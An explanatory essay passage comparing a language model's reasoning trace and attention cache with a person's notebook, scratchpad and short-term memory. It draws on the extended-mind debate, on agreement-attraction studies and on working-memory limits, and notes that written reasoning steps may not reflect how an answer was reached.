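Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, object that a close connection to a thinker doesn't make something part of the thinking. They use the term "coupling-constitution fallacy" for the mistake of inferring that it does. The nerve cells that control a muscle, for example, are closely connected to it but aren't part of it. For Adams and Aizawa, the kind of process that takes place in an object matters. They hold that thinking has to involve some representations whose meaning, unlike that of written words, doesn't depend on social convention. They also argue that brains and everyday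 tools process information in different ways.

In *Cognitive Spread*, Adams and Maher deny that the main argument for the extended mind commits this fallacy. Clark and Chalmers rely on more than a connection, since they claim Otto's notebook does the same job as memory. But that claim depends on which differences matter. They consider it a shallow difference that Otto has to read the address, and their critics could reasonably disagree.

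While a model is writing a reasoning trace, the trace resembles Otto's notebook in many ways, because it stays available and the model often continues from what it contains without correcting it. But the philosophical dispute is about what counts as part of a mind, and both sides can agree that Otto would get lost without his notebook. The dispute therefore doesn't settle whether a model would get the wrong answer without its written steps, which has to be tested by experiment.

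Otto's notebook is also a better comparison for the tokens than for the cache, because anyone who knows the language can read his notes, while the vectors in the cache can contain results that never appear in the text.

### Attention as a model of human memory

Adams and Aizawa point to laws of memory formation and recall as a sign that human thinking is a distinctive kind of process. Psycholinguists have used people's grammatical mistakes to compare attention in language models with human recall.

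In "The key to the cabinets are on the table", the verb should be "is", but people often write such sentences or fail to notice the error, which is called agreement attraction. On one account, the verb prompts a search of memory for a noun with matching features. "Cabinets" is plural, like "are", so the search can retrieve it instead of "key". This search resembles an attention head comparing a query vector with the key vectors of earlier tokens.

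According to *Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction* (2026), Ryu and Lewis (2021) linked human behaviour on such sentences to two measures from language models. One was surprisal, which is higher the less probable the model considered a word. The other was based on attention and used entropy to measure how widely it was spread:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

Here p_i is the share of attention that goes to word i. If 90% of the verb's attention goes to "key" and 10% to "cabinets", the entropy is about 0.33. If the attention is split equally between them, the entropy is about 0.69. A higher value means the attention is less concentrated on one noun, which would correspond to competition between memories in a person.

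The 2026 study took surprisal from GPT-2-style models but attention from BERT-style models, in which words can also attend to later words. Its attention measure therefore comes from a different kind of model than the ones that write chains of thought.

Human memory is more limited than a cache that keeps every token. *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference* (2023) reports that a model with restricted memory reproduces the interference found in human sentence processing. *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (2022) examines why surprisal from larger transformers predicts human reading times less well, even though larger models are usually better at predicting text.

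All of this research compares attention with recall, where a person retrieves a word without looking at it again. Recall resembles attention's lookup more closely than looking back at a page does.

### People and models compared

| | Person with paper | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| What is stored | Marks on the page, and whatever the person remembers | Tokens, and a key and value for each token at every layer |
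| Can it be revised? | Yes, the person can cross out a line or reinterpret it | The stored vectors stay fixed, but the model can write a correction |
| Is looking back chosen? | Partly, and it takes time | Lookup happens at every token, but its focus varies |
| How many places at once? | A small area of the page during each pause of the eyes | The whole cache in a standard transformer, as a weighted blend |
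| What survives without the page? | A few items in short-term memory, and anything learned more firmly | Only what the vectors of the remaining tokens contain |

A colleague who reads a person's page of working doesn't get that person's memories of writing it. But another copy of the same model, given the full text, computes the same vectors again, apart from rounding differences. The text is therefore enough to restore everything the first copy had stored, although a human reader can't see most of that information.

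Looking back also takes a reader extra time, because each pause of the eyes typically lasts 200 to 250 milliseconds. A standard transformer takes no longer to attend to the question than to the previous line. Restating the question is more like a person's decision to look back, because the extra tokens take time to generate.

Without paper, people can keep track of only a few things at once. *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001) argues that the limit is three to five chunks, fewer than the often-quoted seven. Someone multiplying 47 by 86 in their head is already near that limit, because they have to remember both numbers and 282 (47 × 6) while working out 3,760 (47 × 80) with its carry. If they forget the 282, they can still remember what they were trying to do and start again. A model that loses every entry in its cache has no record of the problem, though its trained weights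 still let it multiply.

### What the comparison gets right and wrong

As with a person's scratchpad, writing down intermediate results can make a long calculation possible for a model, and a wrong result can spoil the lines that depend on it. In both cases, the written steps may not be how the answer was reached. A pupil who already knows that 47 × 86 is 4,042 may write the three lines only because the teacher wants to see them. Even a pupil who works out the answer on the page omits some steps, such as the carry of 4 on the way to 282. Orderly steps from a model are no better evidence than the pupil's that the steps produced the answer.

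The comparison is misleading about what happens between one line and the next. Someone who isn't looking at the question has to rely on memory, so "let me re-read the question" normally means they are about to look at it again. A model has the same access to the question before and after writing those words, as long as the question stays in the cache.

The comparison also makes a model's checking seem more independent of its first reading than it may be. A person who misread 47 as 41 can look at the page again and see the right number. If a model's vectors for part of the question reflect a misreading, every later lookup returns those same vectors. The model may still recover if other tokens or layers hold the correct information, or if it quotes the question correctly.
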